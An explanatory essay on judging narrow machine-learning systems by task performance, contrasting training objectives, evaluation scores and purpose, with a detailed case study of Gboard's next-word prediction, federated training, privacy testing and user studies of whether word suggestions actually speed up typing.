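# Task performance as a measure of intelligence in narrow machine-learning systems

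## What does it mean to judge a narrow system by how well it does its job?

A narrow system is a computer program that people build for one job and judge by that job alone. Examples include programs that suggest the next word on a phone keyboard, forecast the weather, or find a route across town. The Santa Fe Institute's *Artificial Intelligence*, a lecture from an online course, distinguishes narrow AI by the fact that nobody expects it to do other tasks, even closely similar ones. The lecture includes GPS navigation among its examples.

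When people call a narrow machine-learning system intelligent, they usually mean that it does its job well, and they cite a figure such as words guessed correctly, degrees of forecast error, or minutes saved. The figure's usefulness depends on which part of the system it measures and how closely it tracks what people wanted the system to do.

### The three systems

All three systems use machine learning. Programmers set up a program with many adjustable values instead of writing out the rules for getting from input to output. A training procedure then changes those values little by little, over many recorded examples, until the program's outputs come close to the recorded ones. The systems differ in how much of each was produced by training.

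The learned part of the keyboard is a set of probabilities. Given the words so far, a language model assigns every word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. After "see you" it might give "tomorrow" 0.30, "soon" 0.25 and "later" 0.20, and spread the rest over thousands of other words. The keyboard then shows the three most probable words. Programmers chose that number and where the buttons go.

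A learned weather model is trained to produce the forecast itself. Its input is a description of the current atmosphere (temperature, wind, pressure and humidity at points on a grid over the globe), and its output is the same kind of description for some hours later. Feeding the output back in as a new input extends the forecast to days ahead. Conventional models instead compute the change from equations of physics. Learned models usually still depend on those equations indirectly, because their starting description comes from a conventional forecasting centre.

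The most visible part of a route planner, finding the route, involves no learning. The planner stores the road network as junctions joined by stretches of road, and gives each stretch an edge weight, such as its length or the time it takes to drive. A search algorithm, of a kind that has existed since the 1950s, then finds the chain of stretches with the lowest total weight. Learning comes in mainly with the travel times. A model uses records of past journeys to predict how long each stretch will take at, for example, five on a Friday afternoon, and the driver sees the prediction for the whole route as the ETA (estimated time of arrival). So when a satnav sends someone down a bad road, the search has usually worked correctly, but the travel times or the map were wrong, or the driver cared about something that the edge weights leave out.

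### Training objective, evaluation score and purpose

"Doing the job well" can mean three easily confused things. The training objective (also called the loss) is the number the training procedure minimizes or maximizes. The evaluation score is the number engineers use to judge the trained system. The purpose is what people want the system for, and both numbers are only proxies for it.

Suppose the person who typed "see you" goes on to type "later". A common training objective for word predictors is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the word the person typed, here −ln 0.20, or about 1.6. If the model had given "later" a probability of 0.40, the figure would have been about 0.9, so training adjusts the model's parameters to raise that probability. The evaluation score might be top-k accuracy, the share of cases in which the right word is among the first k guesses.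 This prediction counts as correct with k = 3 but not with k = 1. Neither number measures how much the predictor reduces the effort of sending a message, which is its purpose. Even a correct suggestion saves very little effort for someone who can type "later" in half a second.

Engineers have a practical reason not to train directly on the evaluation score. Raising the probability of "later" from 0.20 to 0.21 leaves top-three accuracy unchanged, so that score can't guide small adjustments during training, whereas the logarithm of that probability changes with each one.

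| System | Training objective | Evaluation score | Purpose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keyboard | High probability for the word people really typed next | Top-k accuracy | Writing what one means with less effort |
| Weather model | Low mean squared error (the average of the squared differences between prediction and outcome) | Forecast error at a given number of days ahead | Knowing what weather to prepare for |
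| Route planner | Low error in predicted travel times (the search has no training objective) | ETA error, or minutes saved against another route | Getting there in good time, by a road one is willing to drive |

An evaluation score also involves a decision about how to combine many cases into one number. The Spanish computer scientist Hernández-Orallo (2016), in *AI Evaluation*, writes the usual choice as a weighted average:

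Φ(π, M, p) = Σ p(μ) · E[R(π, μ)], with the sum running over every problem μ in M

Here π is the system, M is the set of problems, and R(π, μ) is the system's result on one problem. E is the expected value, since the result may vary between attempts. The weight p(μ) is each problem's share of the total, and somebody has to choose it. If the weights follow how often people make each trip, daily commutes dominate the score, and a route planner can score very well while failing on mountain roads. An alternative on his list replaces the sum with the minimum, which gives the worst-case result. He notes that worst-case scores are harder to inflate by doing well on many easy problems. The choice matters for a weather model because a year contains many calm days and perhaps one destructive storm.

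### What a score has to be compared with

Suppose a weather model is right about rain 90% of the time. In a town where nine days out of ten are dry, a forecaster who says "dry" every morning is also right 90% of the time, so the model is no more accurate. A model that was right 95% of the time would make half as many errors. The forecaster who always says "dry" is a baseline, a simpler or older method whose score the new system has to beat. Much of the argument over whether a system is any good is about whether the baseline was too easy.

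The test also has to use unseen data. A program that simply stored every message in its training data could complete all of those messages perfectly and be useless on the next one, so engineers hold some messages back and compute the evaluation score on those. This helps less once the same test has been public for a while. Hernández-Orallo describes how systems come to specialise in a small public collection of test problems. The extreme case is a technique called the "big switch", in which the program recognises which test problem it has in front of it and produces an answer that somebody wired in beforehand. He would prefer very large collections, or problems that nobody discloses until the evaluation. (Weather forecasters are lucky in this respect. Tomorrow's weather is a test that nobody has seen.)

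Held-back data normally comes from the same source as the training data, but the cases a system handles in use may differ from both. This difference is called distribution shift. A travel-time model trained on last year's traffic will be wrong around a bridge that closed this morning, however well it did on last year's held-back journeys.

These evaluations all use stored records. Engineers can also test a system on its users with an A/B test. They randomly give some users one version of a keyboard and the rest another, then compare, for instance, how many words a minute each group types. Random assignment matters because people who volunteer for a new keyboard may well already be faster typists. An A/B test can come closer than stored records to measuring whether a system serves its purpose, but someone still has to choose what to measure.

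The chosen measure is subject to Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, which holds that a measure stops measuring well when it becomes a target. Suppose a team counts how often people tap the words a keyboard suggests. At first the count probably tracks how useful the suggestions are. Then the team tries to raise the count and finds that bigger buttons work, as does offering "the" and "you" at every opportunity, although people would have typed those words just as quickly. Taps increase, but writing gets no easier. Training is an extreme case because the procedure only optimizes one number, which is a good reason to judge the result by a different one.

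### Where the performance view comes from

Judging a machine by what it does is about as old as the name "artificial intelligence". McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) based *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* on the conjecture that a machine could in principle simulate any feature of intelligence that someone could describe precisely enough. One of their aims was to have machines "solve kinds of problems now reserved for humans".

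The sentence that later writers quote most often for the performance view comes from a list of interested people that circulates with the proposal but is not part of it. The list's wording suggests that the organisers drew it up after the summer project. The sentence describes the problem as making a machine "behave in ways that would be called intelligent if a human were so behaving", and leaves out how the machine produces the behaviour. The proposal itself focuses less exclusively on behaviour. In his part of it, Marvin Minsky describes a machine that would build an abstract model of its surroundings and try out solutions in that model first. He expected its behaviour to look clever as a result.

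McCarthy and colleagues also called a problem well-defined if a mechanical test can settle whether a proposed answer is valid. Next-word prediction and weather forecasting nearly fit this definition, because their outputs can be checked against the word the person types or the weather that day. The question of whether the suggestion or forecast helped anyone does not fit it at all. I think that definition already contained a good part of the gap between a system's score and its purpose.

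Minsky's own definition of AI, from 1968, refers to tasks instead of behaviour. As quoted by Hernández-Orallo, it describes AI as the science of making machines capable of "tasks that would require intelligence if done by [humans]". Others soon defined AI in similar terms. *Some Definitions of "Artificial Intelligence"* (Rapaport, 2022) lists a 1971 version by the computer scientist Nils Nilsson, for whom the goal was machines that perform tasks "normally requiring human intelligence".

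By this standard the keyboard, the weather model and the satnav all count as AI without difficulty. But the definition has a conditional in it. Multiplying two eight-digit numbers takes a person some intelligence, and most people would say that it takes a pocket calculator none. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence*, the behaviour wording and the task wording both "duck the question" of whether a deed that indicates intelligence in a human also indicates it in a machine. (The AI researcher François Chollet goes further and objects that skill at a task is not intelligence in the first place.)

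### Performance and ability

Hernández-Orallo distinguishes two kinds of evaluation. Task-oriented evaluation checks how well a system does a particular task. Ability-oriented evaluation tries to find out what a system can do or learn to do, including tasks that nobody prepared it for. An ability, in his sense, is a property that lets its owner perform well across a range of information-processing tasks. It may be necessary for a task without being sufficient, as spatial ability is for driving a car. Evaluators can't observe an ability directly, so they use tasks to measure it.

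He writes that in task-oriented evaluation "we measure performance, and not intelligence". Successful systems often solve a problem quite differently from people, and they contain a lot of knowledge that their designers put there. He suggests that the research team behind the program Deep Blue, helped by a powerful computer, deserves the credit for beating the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. But he adds that it would be unfair to say that current systems, especially those that learn, show no intelligent behaviour.

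He still thinks task-oriented evaluation suits specialised systems, because their goals are clear and a precise definition of the task provides a measure of performance. This seems largely correct for a satnav. A driver who wants to reach the airport has no use for a measurement of the satnav's general reasoning. The weak point is the definition, because whoever writes it decides which parts of the system's purpose to leave out.

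A task score is a much poorer guide to anything beyond the task. In *Identifying artificial intelligence capabilities*, a chapter for the OECD, Hernández-Orallo gives the example of chess programs, which passed the best humans in the late 1990s. Programs took another 20 years to reach human level at Go, a seemingly similar board game, and did so with a completely different approach. He therefore prefers ability-oriented evaluation for finding out what else AI can do. The same chapter treats phone navigation and predictive text as extensions of the person who uses them. The driver still decides where to go, and young people text very fast because they use the hints. He concludes that tests of people should let them keep such tools. The argument is also relevant to testing the tools, because whether a keyboard serves its purpose depends on what the typist can do with it.

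Meertens, Lee and Deroy (2026), in *Just aware enough*, want an evaluation that predicts how a system will perform at its task and still lets people compare its abilities with those of other systems. They also see an advantage in narrowness, because people can explain, monitor and regulate a specialised system more easily when its scope and performance criteria are limited.

Changing opinions about what requires intelligence further complicate Minsky's definition. Once a machine can do a task, people tend to stop counting the task as a sign of intelligence, a tendency called the AI effect. Rapaport's list includes an early form of it, a 1971 remark that AI is a collective name for problems that nobody yet knows how to solve properly by computer. Rapaport adds that a problem therefore drops out of AI as soon as somebody solves it. The list also includes a 1994 newsgroup post, which its writer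 labelled cynical. The writer recalls that windows and menus once passed for an AI technique, and that a menu was a list of the words the computer could understand.

Some people regard the AI effect as moving the goalposts. Others think it can reflect a real discovery, because watching a program play chess by searching through enormous numbers of positions may teach people that chess never required the abilities they had supposed. Which view is right probably varies from task to task. Either way, the evaluation scores stay the same. For example, a satnav's ETA is just as accurate after people stop calling the satnav intelligent.

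## How is a keyboard's next-word prediction scored?

Gboard, Google's phone keyboard, is a good example because its engineers have published both its design and the results of tests on millions of phones. The design comes first because several scores depend on parts of the keyboard other than the language model.

### From typed words to probabilities

A neural network computes with numbers, so the keyboard looks up each typed word in a fixed vocabulary and replaces it with a list of numbers called a vector. Training sets these numbers, and words used in similar ways tend to get similar vectors. In *Two Models are Better than One*, Suliman and Leith (2022) extracted the next-word network from the Gboard app and found a vocabulary of 9,502 words, each represented by 96 numbers. All other words shared a single "unknown" entry.

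The vectors then go, one word at a time, into a layer of 670 units. The layer is a long short-term memory (LSTM), a type of network that keeps a running state and updates it with every word. Its state after "I am running" therefore depends on all three words and their order. The network condenses the state to 96 numbers and multiplies these with the vector of every word in the vocabulary, which produces a raw score z for each word. A function called softmax turns the raw scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

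p(word i) = exp(z_i) / Σ exp(z_j), with the sum running over every word j in the vocabulary

Training again minimizes the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the typed word. The average of this value over many words is the cross-entropy, which large language models are also trained to minimize.

*Neural Search Space in Gboard Decoder* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a successor to the 2022 model that keeps the dimensions of 96 and 670 but has a vocabulary of 30,000 words and 6.4 million adjustable values. The model is still tiny because the keyboard has to react to a key press within about 20 milliseconds, even on cheap phones.

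### From probabilities to words on the screen

Fingers are wide and keys are small. Zhang and colleagues cite a finding that 8% to 9% of letters come out wrong if the keyboard simply takes the key under the finger. Gboard therefore has a decoder, which searches for the word that best explains both the touches and the words before them. Sivek and Riley (2022), in *Spatial model personalization in Gboard*, give the rule as a sum of two logarithms:

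score(w) = SM(w; touches) + LM(w; previous words)

LM is the language model's log probability for the word w. SM, the spatial score, is the log probability of the touches if the person meant to type w. Each touch lowers SM by d²/(2σ²), up to a fixed maximum, where d is the touch's distance from the centre of the intended key, measured in key widths and heights, and σ is a constant that describes how widely touches scatter.

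Suppose someone has typed "I am running" and wants "late", but the third touch lands on R, 0.4 of a key width from the centre of R and 0.6 from the centre of T. With σ = 0.5, the touch lowers the log score of "lare" by 0.32 and that of "late" by 0.72, so the finger position slightly favours "lare". The language model gives "late" a probability of 0.40, or −0.92 as a logarithm. "Lare" is not in the dictionary, and a cruder letter-by-letter model gives it perhaps 1 in 100,000, or −11.51. If the other touches landed at the centres of their keys, the totals are −1.64 for "late" and −11.83 for "lare". For most languages at the time of Sivek and Riley's tests, Gboard autocorrected whenever the best alternative had a higher total than the letters as typed, subject to some extra conditions. Changing "lare" to "late" would be a mistake if the person meant the surname Lare. *Federated Learning Of Out-Of-Vocabulary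 Words* (2019) points out that a keyboard may "correct" a word missing from its dictionary even when the person typed it perfectly.

The keyboard finds completions with the same kind of search, using only the first letters of the word. When it suggests a next word, there are no touches to interpret yet, so it ranks candidates using only the language model.

The current decoder uses its language model twice. In the first pass, it generates candidates by turning the network's probabilities into a graph of possible next words. It drops any word with a probability below about 3 in 10 million, which usually leaves 1,000 to 5,000 words. The full dictionary has 170,000 words, far more than the network's vocabulary, so the decoder scores the words outside that vocabulary by combining the network's probability for "unknown word" with a general frequency score. It then follows the paths through the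 graph that fit the touches and abandons the others. If someone misses the space bar and types "howmany", the decoder runs the network again with "how" added to the context, so that it can score "many" as the next word. In the second pass, the decoder re-ranks the surviving candidates with the language model.

### Scores from stored text

The following probabilities for the message "I am running late" are invented. Each word's rank is its place in the model's list of guesses just before the person types it.

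| Word | Probability | −ln p | Rank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| I | 0.25 | 1.39 | 1 |
| am | 0.20 | 1.61 | 2 |
| running | 0.02 | 3.91 | 10 |
| late | 0.40 | 0.92 | 1 |

The cross-entropy is the average of the third column, about 1.96. Engineers usually report its exponential, called perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln p(w_i | earlier words))

Here N is the number of words, and the perplexity is about 7.1. A model that gave the right word one chance in 7.1 every time would get the same figure, and lower is better. Top-1 accuracy is 50%, since two of the four words were the model's first guess, and top-3 accuracy is 75%. (Papers on keyboards often call these figures recall.)

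The keystroke saving rate compares the letters in the message with the letters the person still has to type before the right word appears among the suggestions. Popov, Kudinov and colleagues (2017), in *Differentially Private Distributed Learning for Language Modeling Tasks*, define it as

KSS = (N_total − N_typed) / N_total × 100%

and leave out spaces. "I am running late" has 14 letters. Three of its words appear on the strip before the person types anything. Suppose "running" appears after "ru". The person then types 2 letters, so the saving is 12/14, or 86%. This formula treats a tap on a suggestion as free. If each of the four taps counts as a keystroke, the saving drops to 8/14, or 57%. (Choosing "I" from the strip saves nothing at all, since it replaces one tap with another.) Both versions assume a person who notices every correct suggestion at once. *Simulating Word Suggestion Usage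 in Mobile Typing to Guide Intelligent Text Entry* (2026) cites studies in which reading the suggestions took attention away from typing, so saved keystrokes need not mean saved time.

Perplexity can improve even when the suggestions don't change. Suppose that after "I am" the three most probable words are "not" (0.10), "going" (0.08) and "so" (0.07). A new model raises "running" from 0.02 to 0.04 and lowers the probabilities of rare words far down the list to compensate. Perplexity for the message falls by 16%, from 7.1 to 5.9, but "running" is still not among the top three. If the person types "r", the strip shows "really", "ready" and "right" under both models, provided all three have probabilities above 0.04, and "running" appears after "ru" as before. Top-k accuracy and keystroke savings are unchanged. The gain might still matter to the decoder, because doubling the word's probability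 adds 0.69 to its total, which can change a close decision about a mistyped letter.

Popov and colleagues at Samsung found that a small drop in perplexity might not improve keystroke savings, although large drops did. They tested a model trained on Wikipedia on tweets, where its perplexity was 336 and it saved 49.7% of keystrokes. After 300 rounds of further training on Twitter text, its perplexity fell to 109 and the saving rose to 58.4%. The relationship also depends on the text. The original model had a perplexity of 100 on Wikipedia and saved 67.9% of keystrokes there, but one of the models further trained on Twitter text reached the same perplexity on tweets and saved only 59.0%. One likely reason is that encyclopedias use longer words, so a correct guess replaces more letters.

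Comparing perplexities is also risky because the figure depends on what counts as one unit of text. In *Neural Polysynthetic Language Modelling*, Schwartz, Tyers and colleagues (2020) trained similar models on several languages, including Inuktitut, in which a single word can carry the content of an English sentence. With one method of splitting up words, perplexity per character was 2.31 for Inuktitut and 2.53 for English, so Inuktitut looked slightly easier to predict. Perplexity per word for the same models was 1,469 for Inuktitut and 49 for English. Even within one language, perplexities can't be compared between two keyboards with different vocabularies, because the formula has no sensible value for a word that one of them lacks.

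Keystroke savings and top-3 accuracy avoid the vocabulary problem, and people can measure them on a competitor's keyboard without access to its model. In *An Embedded Deep Learning based Word Prediction*, Yu, Kulkarni and colleagues (2017) had three evaluators test five keyboards this way for Samsung. Samsung's new model came first, saving 65.1% of keystrokes and predicting 34.4% of words in its top three suggestions. Apple's keyboard came second with 64.4% and 33.7%, and Google's came last with 58.9% and 28.0%. The savings are much larger than the share of words predicted because a keyboard can also suggest a word after the user has typed part of it. After "pub", for example, "published" was one of the new model's top two suggestions. Samsung's first place is weak evidence that its model was better, because the company's researchers chose the test sentences and the set contained only 926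 words. The lead over Apple in top-3 accuracy was about six words.

### Scores from people typing

Google's live tests mostly use two other measures, which need a person at the keyboard. The words modified ratio (WMR) is the share of words that people change after first entering them. Suppose a person enters four words, the keyboard turns "late" into "lake", and the person goes back to fix it. The WMR is 25%. Words per minute (WPM) is the number of words entered divided by the time taken. Entering the four words in six seconds is 40 WPM, but if the fix takes another two seconds, the speed falls to 30 WPM.

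Google uses WMR as a proxy for the error rate, which it cannot compute because in these tests it never sees the text and so does not know what people meant to type. Sivek and Riley acknowledge that the two can differ. The WMR is 0% if someone sends "I am running lake" without noticing the mistake, and 25% again if someone types "late" correctly but then decides that "behind" sounds better.

Improvements on these measures are very small. Zhang and colleagues ran an A/B test of the neural first pass against the older n-gram model, which uses stored statistics on short sequences of words. Gboard's WMR was between 4.5% and 7% for the languages they studied. The new decoder lowered it by a relative 1.19% in British English and 0.26% in US English. In US English, this comes to one or two fewer changed words in every 10,000. Typing speed rose by 0.40% in British English and 0.06% in US English.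 Zhang and colleagues had expected the smaller US gain because the US baseline was already much stronger. They treat any relative change in WMR above 0.1% as significant, a low threshold that seems reasonable given how many people use the keyboard and how long Google has been tuning it.

Scores from stored text do not always predict these live results. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing and Adapting Error Correction Data for Mobile Large Language Model Applications*, report such a mismatch for the larger models that Google uses to correct whole passages. To correct for it, they changed the weights p(μ) in the average that Hernández-Orallo describes, giving more weight to test sentences that resembled real phone typing and fitting the weights to the live results of ten earlier models. The reweighted score predicted live results better than a plain average did, although ten models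 is a small sample.

### The first federated word predictor

The best public record of the same keyboard models in both kinds of test is an older paper, *Federated Learning for Mobile Keyboard Prediction* (2018). In it, Hard, Rao and colleagues trained Gboard's next-word network without collecting the messages it learned from. In this method, called federated learning, a server sends the current model to hundreds of phones. Each phone calculates adjustments that fit the model to its owner's text and sends back only those adjustments, which the server averages into a new model. Phones took part only while idle, charging and on an unmetered connection. After 3,000 rounds of this process over four to five days, the model had processed 600 million sentences from 1.5 million phones.

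Hard and colleagues compared their next-word prediction network with an n-gram baseline and with an identical network trained on a server, using 7.5 billion logged sentences that users had agreed to share. All scores are percentages.

| Measure | N-gram baseline | Server-trained | Federated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top-1 accuracy, server logs | 13.0 | 16.5 | 16.4 |
| Top-3 accuracy, server logs | 22.1 | 27.1 | 27.0 |
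| Top-1 accuracy, text on phones | 12.5 | 15.0 | 15.8 |
| Top-1 accuracy, live | 5.24 | 5.76 | 5.82 |
| Top-3 accuracy, live | 11.05 | 13.63 | 13.75 |
| Suggestions clicked, live | 2.13 | 2.36 | 2.35 |

The two networks did equally well on the server logs, but the federated one did better on text stored on phones. Hard and colleagues believe that this text is closer to what people type, since the logs held only short snippets from Google's own apps. The phone results suggest that federated training, besides protecting privacy, gave the network better examples to learn from, which the log results alone would not have shown.

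Accuracy is much lower live than on the logs for all three models, partly because Google includes in the total every time the suggestions appear, even when somebody opens the keyboard and types nothing. The federated network's top-1 accuracy was 26% higher than the baseline's on the logs, but only 11% higher live.

People also evidently typed out many words that the strip already showed. The strip contained the right word 13.75% of the time, but people clicked only 2.35% of the suggestions. Even if that figure counts each of the strip's three words separately, people used at most about 7% of the strips. A top-3 score counts every correct suggestion as a success, including the ones people ignored.

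### A test in which nothing was supposed to change

Federated learning keeps messages on the phone, but the adjustments that leave it still carry information. Using the network they had extracted from Gboard, Suliman and Leith showed that someone who can see an individual phone's adjustments can often recover the words its owner typed. Google therefore adds differential privacy to the training. The training procedure mixes random noise into the adjustments, so that the finished model would have come out almost the same without any one phone's data. A number called the privacy budget limits how much difference one phone can make, and a smaller budget means stronger protection. In the simplest case the budget is

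ρ = Δ² / (2s²)

where Δ is the most that one phone can shift the total and s is the standard deviation of the noise. Cutting ρ to a third then takes about 1.7 times as much noise, and noise makes it harder for the model to learn. The other option is to reduce Δ.

*Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a new Google system that reduces what each phone contributes. Phones now upload encrypted text once, to sealed hardware on Google's servers where only programs on a public list can decrypt it. The training program no longer has to wait for phones to become idle, so it can spread each phone's contributions evenly. For one English model, the maximum number of rounds any phone took part in fell from eight to three, and the gap between those rounds more than tripled. The new system could meet a given privacy budget with a little over half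 the noise the old one needed.

Daly and colleagues then ran an A/B test on Gboard with 3.5 million devices in each arm. The best new model had a privacy budget of 0.215, about a third of the 0.641 for the model already in use. They describe the effect on WPM and WMR as neutral.

Unlike in most A/B tests, Google wanted to see no change, because the gain had already come from the way the model was trained and the test only had to check whether the new model made typing worse. The result is good evidence that it didn't, but only if the test could have detected a loss. A test on a few hundred phones would probably have found no difference even if the new model had been noticeably worse. With 3.5 million devices in each arm, a loss as large as the gains that Zhang and colleagues reported for most languages should have shown up. Daly and colleagues give no margins for the two measures, however,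 so a very small loss remains possible.

None of the scores in this section could have shown the improvement in privacy. They all depend on what the keyboard suggests and what people do with the suggestions, whereas the privacy budget describes the procedure that produced the model. Two models could make identical suggestions on every test message even if one had a far weaker privacy guarantee. A loss of privacy can even raise accuracy. If a model memorised someone's home address during training, its top-3 accuracy on that person's messages would go up.

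## Does a better word predictor help people write?

People want word suggestions so that they can write what they mean with less effort. Typing speed is a rough measure of that effort, and most studies have found that people who use suggestions type more slowly, or barely faster, than they would without them. Researchers have less often studied whether people still write what they meant to.

### Typing speed with suggestions

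In *How do People Type on Mobile Devices?*, Palin, Feit and colleagues (2019) asked visitors to a typing-test website to copy 15 English sentences on their own phones. The 37,370 people in the final dataset averaged 36.2 words a minute, where a word is five characters. The researchers could not see which keyboard features people had switched on, so they inferred them from changes in the text. For example, if several characters appeared at once after an ordinary key press, they recorded that the person had picked a suggested word.

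| Help used during the test | Words a minute, everyone | Words a minute, US subsample |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 34.8 | 42.6 |
| Word prediction only | 32.8 | 35.4 |
| Autocorrect only | 43.4 | 46.1 |
| Word prediction and autocorrect | 35.7 | 37.3 |

The researchers selected the US subsample of 1,475 people to match the country's population by age, gender and type of phone. In that smaller group, neither word prediction nor autocorrect made a statistically significant difference compared with typing unaided.

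The table does not show that suggestions slow people down or that autocorrect speeds them up. Slow typists have more reason to pick a suggestion, because each letter takes them longer, so people who use suggestions could have a lower average speed even if suggestions helped all of them. Autocorrect may attract people who type fast and let the phone fix their mistakes. The grouping also misses some of the time spent reading suggestions, because someone who read them before every word but never tapped one would have counted as using no help. The correlation between typing speed and the share of words entered from suggestions was weak, at −0.18, which accounts for about 3% of the variation in speed.

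*Typing Behavior is About More than Speed* (2023) addresses the first of these problems. It analyses 15,162 phone users and controls for natural typing speed, so it compares people who would type about equally fast without help. Slower typists used suggestions more often, but they typed even more slowly when they did. This is better evidence than a plain comparison of groups, but it is not an experiment, because people chose when to use a suggestion. The study also found that a word's length and frequency help predict whether someone will pick it from the suggestions. If people use suggestions for words that they find hard to type anyway, the difficulty of those words explains some of the lost time.

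An experiment avoids this by setting how accurate each person's suggestions are. Roy, Berlioux and colleagues (2021), in *Typing Efficiency and Suggestion Accuracy Influence the Benefits and Adoption*, defined accuracy as the largest share of keystrokes someone could save by taking every correct suggestion as soon as it appeared. They set it at 10%, 50% or 90%, with 12 people at each level. Everyone copied set phrases, so the software had each word in advance and could show or withhold it. For example, showing "calm" once someone had typed "ca" would save three keystrokes, counting the space after the word. Each participant typed on a computer, a tablet and a phone, using only one thumb on the phone.

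Average typing speed across the three devices was 38.2 words a minute with suggestions at 10% accuracy and 50.4 at 90%, the only significant difference between accuracy levels. Most people typed more slowly than they had in an earlier test without suggestions. Only slow typists with very accurate suggestions typed faster, and on computers nobody could expect a gain at any accuracy level. People used about half of the possible savings at 90% accuracy, but only 15% at the lower levels.

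Real keyboards are some way from 90%. Roy and colleagues measured 69% for Apple's desktop suggestion software with three suggestions, on the same collection of phrases. The best and worst of the five phone keyboards in Samsung's comparison were about six points apart in keystroke savings. That gap is a clear win by the standards of keyboard scores, but it would probably make no noticeable difference to anyone's typing speed. (With 12 people at each level, the experiment could not have detected a small gain, and some participants said that the unfamiliar keyboard made them less efficient than usual.)

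### What a glance costs

A simple formula explains why correct suggestions can fail to save time. Each time someone looks at the suggestions, the expected gain is

gain = p · s · t_key − t_look

where p is the chance that the right word is there, s is the number of keystrokes it would save, t_key is the time per keystroke and t_look is the time to look and choose. The average speed of 36.2 words a minute comes to 181 characters a minute, or 0.33 seconds each. For t_look, Kristensson and Müllners (2021), in *Design and Analysis of Intelligent Text Entry Systems*, take 0.45 seconds from earlier research. Tapping the suggestion costs a keystroke too, but the keyboard then adds the space after the word, so the two cancel out.

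With these values, a glance saves time on average only if p · s is greater than 0.45/0.33, or about 1.4 keystrokes. In the table below, the 27% is the top-3 accuracy of Gboard's federated network on Google's server logs, the 63% comes from a simulation by Kristensson and Müllners, and the 60% is invented.

| When the person looks | p | s | t_key (seconds) | Expected gain (seconds) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
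| Before typing a four-letter word | 0.27 | 4 | 0.33 | −0.09 |
| After two letters of a four-letter word | 0.60 | 2 | 0.33 | −0.05 |
| After three letters of an eight-letter word | 0.63 | 5 | 0.33 | +0.59 |
| The same, for a typist twice as fast | 0.63 | 5 | 0.16 | +0.05 |

Checking the suggestions repeatedly adds to the time lost. Suppose someone checks before typing an eight-letter word and again after each letter, and the word appears after the third letter. The four glances take 1.80 seconds, but skipping the last five letters saves only 1.65, so the person loses time even though the suggestion is correct. The keystroke saving rate for this word would still be 63%.

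Kristensson and Müllners simulated many such habits on emails that people had written on phones. They varied how long a word had to be before the simulated typist considered suggestions, how many letters the typist entered before looking at them, and how soon the typist gave up on them. They assumed a faster typist, who took 0.26 seconds per key. Depending on the habit, suggestions slowed typing by as much as 8.8 words a minute or sped it up by as much as 2.9. The best habit was to ignore suggestions for words shorter than six letters and, for longer words, to look only after typing three letters. Looking before typing any letters always slowed the typist down.

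The fastest habit of using suggestions saved only 9.4% of keystrokes. Habits that saved over 40% made the typist slower than one who ignored the suggestions. A person who tries to maximize keystroke savings will therefore usually type more slowly.

When Kristensson and Müllners made the predictions in their simulation more accurate, the best habit was to check them earlier and for shorter words. So users get the full benefit of a better model only if they notice that it has improved and change a habit they are probably not aware of.

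The model assumes that a person follows one rule consistently and needs 0.45 seconds per look. Real people seem to lose more time. Alharbi, Stuerzlinger and Putze (2020), in *The Effects of Predictive Features of Mobile Keyboards on Text Entry Speed*, had 170 people copy phrases with a suggestion bar that the researchers had built themselves, which let them log every suggestion. Using suggestions saved an average of 3.43 characters a phrase but took two seconds longer than typing the word would have. At 0.33 seconds per character, typing 3.43 characters takes only 1.1 seconds, so the looking and choosing must have taken far more than 0.45 seconds in total. The bar was cruder than a current keyboard's, since it matched spellings against a word list, and with a better one people might have looked in vain less often.

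According to the formula, slow typists should gain most. Someone who needs 0.66 seconds a key would gain 0.34 seconds in the second row of the table, where the average typist loses a little. Yet *Typing Behavior is About More than Speed* found that suggestions slow these people down. People who are slow to find a key may also be slow to read three words and choose one. If both tasks take twice as long, a glance still has to save 1.4 keystrokes to make up for the time it takes. Slow typists may also look at the suggestions too often. The data so far don't show which explanation is right.

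Keyboard designers could do some of this arithmetic for the user. Chitnis, Yang and Geramifard (2024), in *Sequential Decision-Making for Inline Text Autocomplete*, point out that systems typically show a suggestion when the language model's confidence passes a threshold, which does not directly account for the effort of switching from typing to reading or the time to decide. A threshold between 40% and 90% would show a suggestion that is 90% certain to be right but saves only one letter, and hide one that is 40% certain but saves six. Under the formula, the first loses 0.15 seconds and the second gains 0.34 seconds.

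An experiment by Quinn and Zhai, which Kristensson and Müllners describe, supports showing fewer suggestions. It compared a keyboard that always made suggestions with one that made them more sparingly and one that made none. People saved the most keystrokes with the keyboard that always made suggestions, but typed most slowly on it.

Autocorrect doesn't require a glance until it makes a mistake. Alharbi and colleagues found that people then needed 5.5 seconds on average to fix it, about as long as typing 17 characters. If correcting one's own typo takes two seconds, autocorrect has to be right at least 73% of the time to save as much time as it wastes, since 0.73 × 2 is about equal to 0.27 × 5.5. Autocorrect had no significant effect on typing speed in the study by Alharbi and colleagues. But an experiment by Banovic and colleagues, which Roy and colleagues cite, found that more accurate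 autocorrect let people make more typing mistakes and type faster. A better language model therefore seems more likely to save people time by correcting their typing than by showing them suggestions. Gboard's neural decoder works partly in this way.

### Reasons other than speed

People keep using suggestions anyway, and there is evidence for two explanations. They may misjudge what suggestions do for them, or they may want something other than speed.

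People may have reasons to use word suggestions even if the suggestions don't speed up their typing. Someone unsure how to spell "definitely" can type "def" and pick the word, and may be happy to spend an extra second on it. *Typing Behavior is About More than Speed* identifies eight ways people use suggestions, including completing a word, correcting one and choosing the next. *Simulating Word Suggestion Usage in Mobile Typing* describes typists as balancing effort, accuracy and personal preference.

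The speed tests were also badly suited to finding such benefits. In the largest one, the sentence stayed on the screen while people copied it, so everyone could see how to spell every word. Unsurprisingly, the share of errors left in the text was about the same with word prediction as without help, at 2.3%. The data contain one hint of a benefit. Faster typists tended to make fewer errors among people who used no help, but this relationship nearly disappeared among those who used predictions or autocorrect. Palin and colleagues take this as a sign that the features make up for novices' higher error rate.

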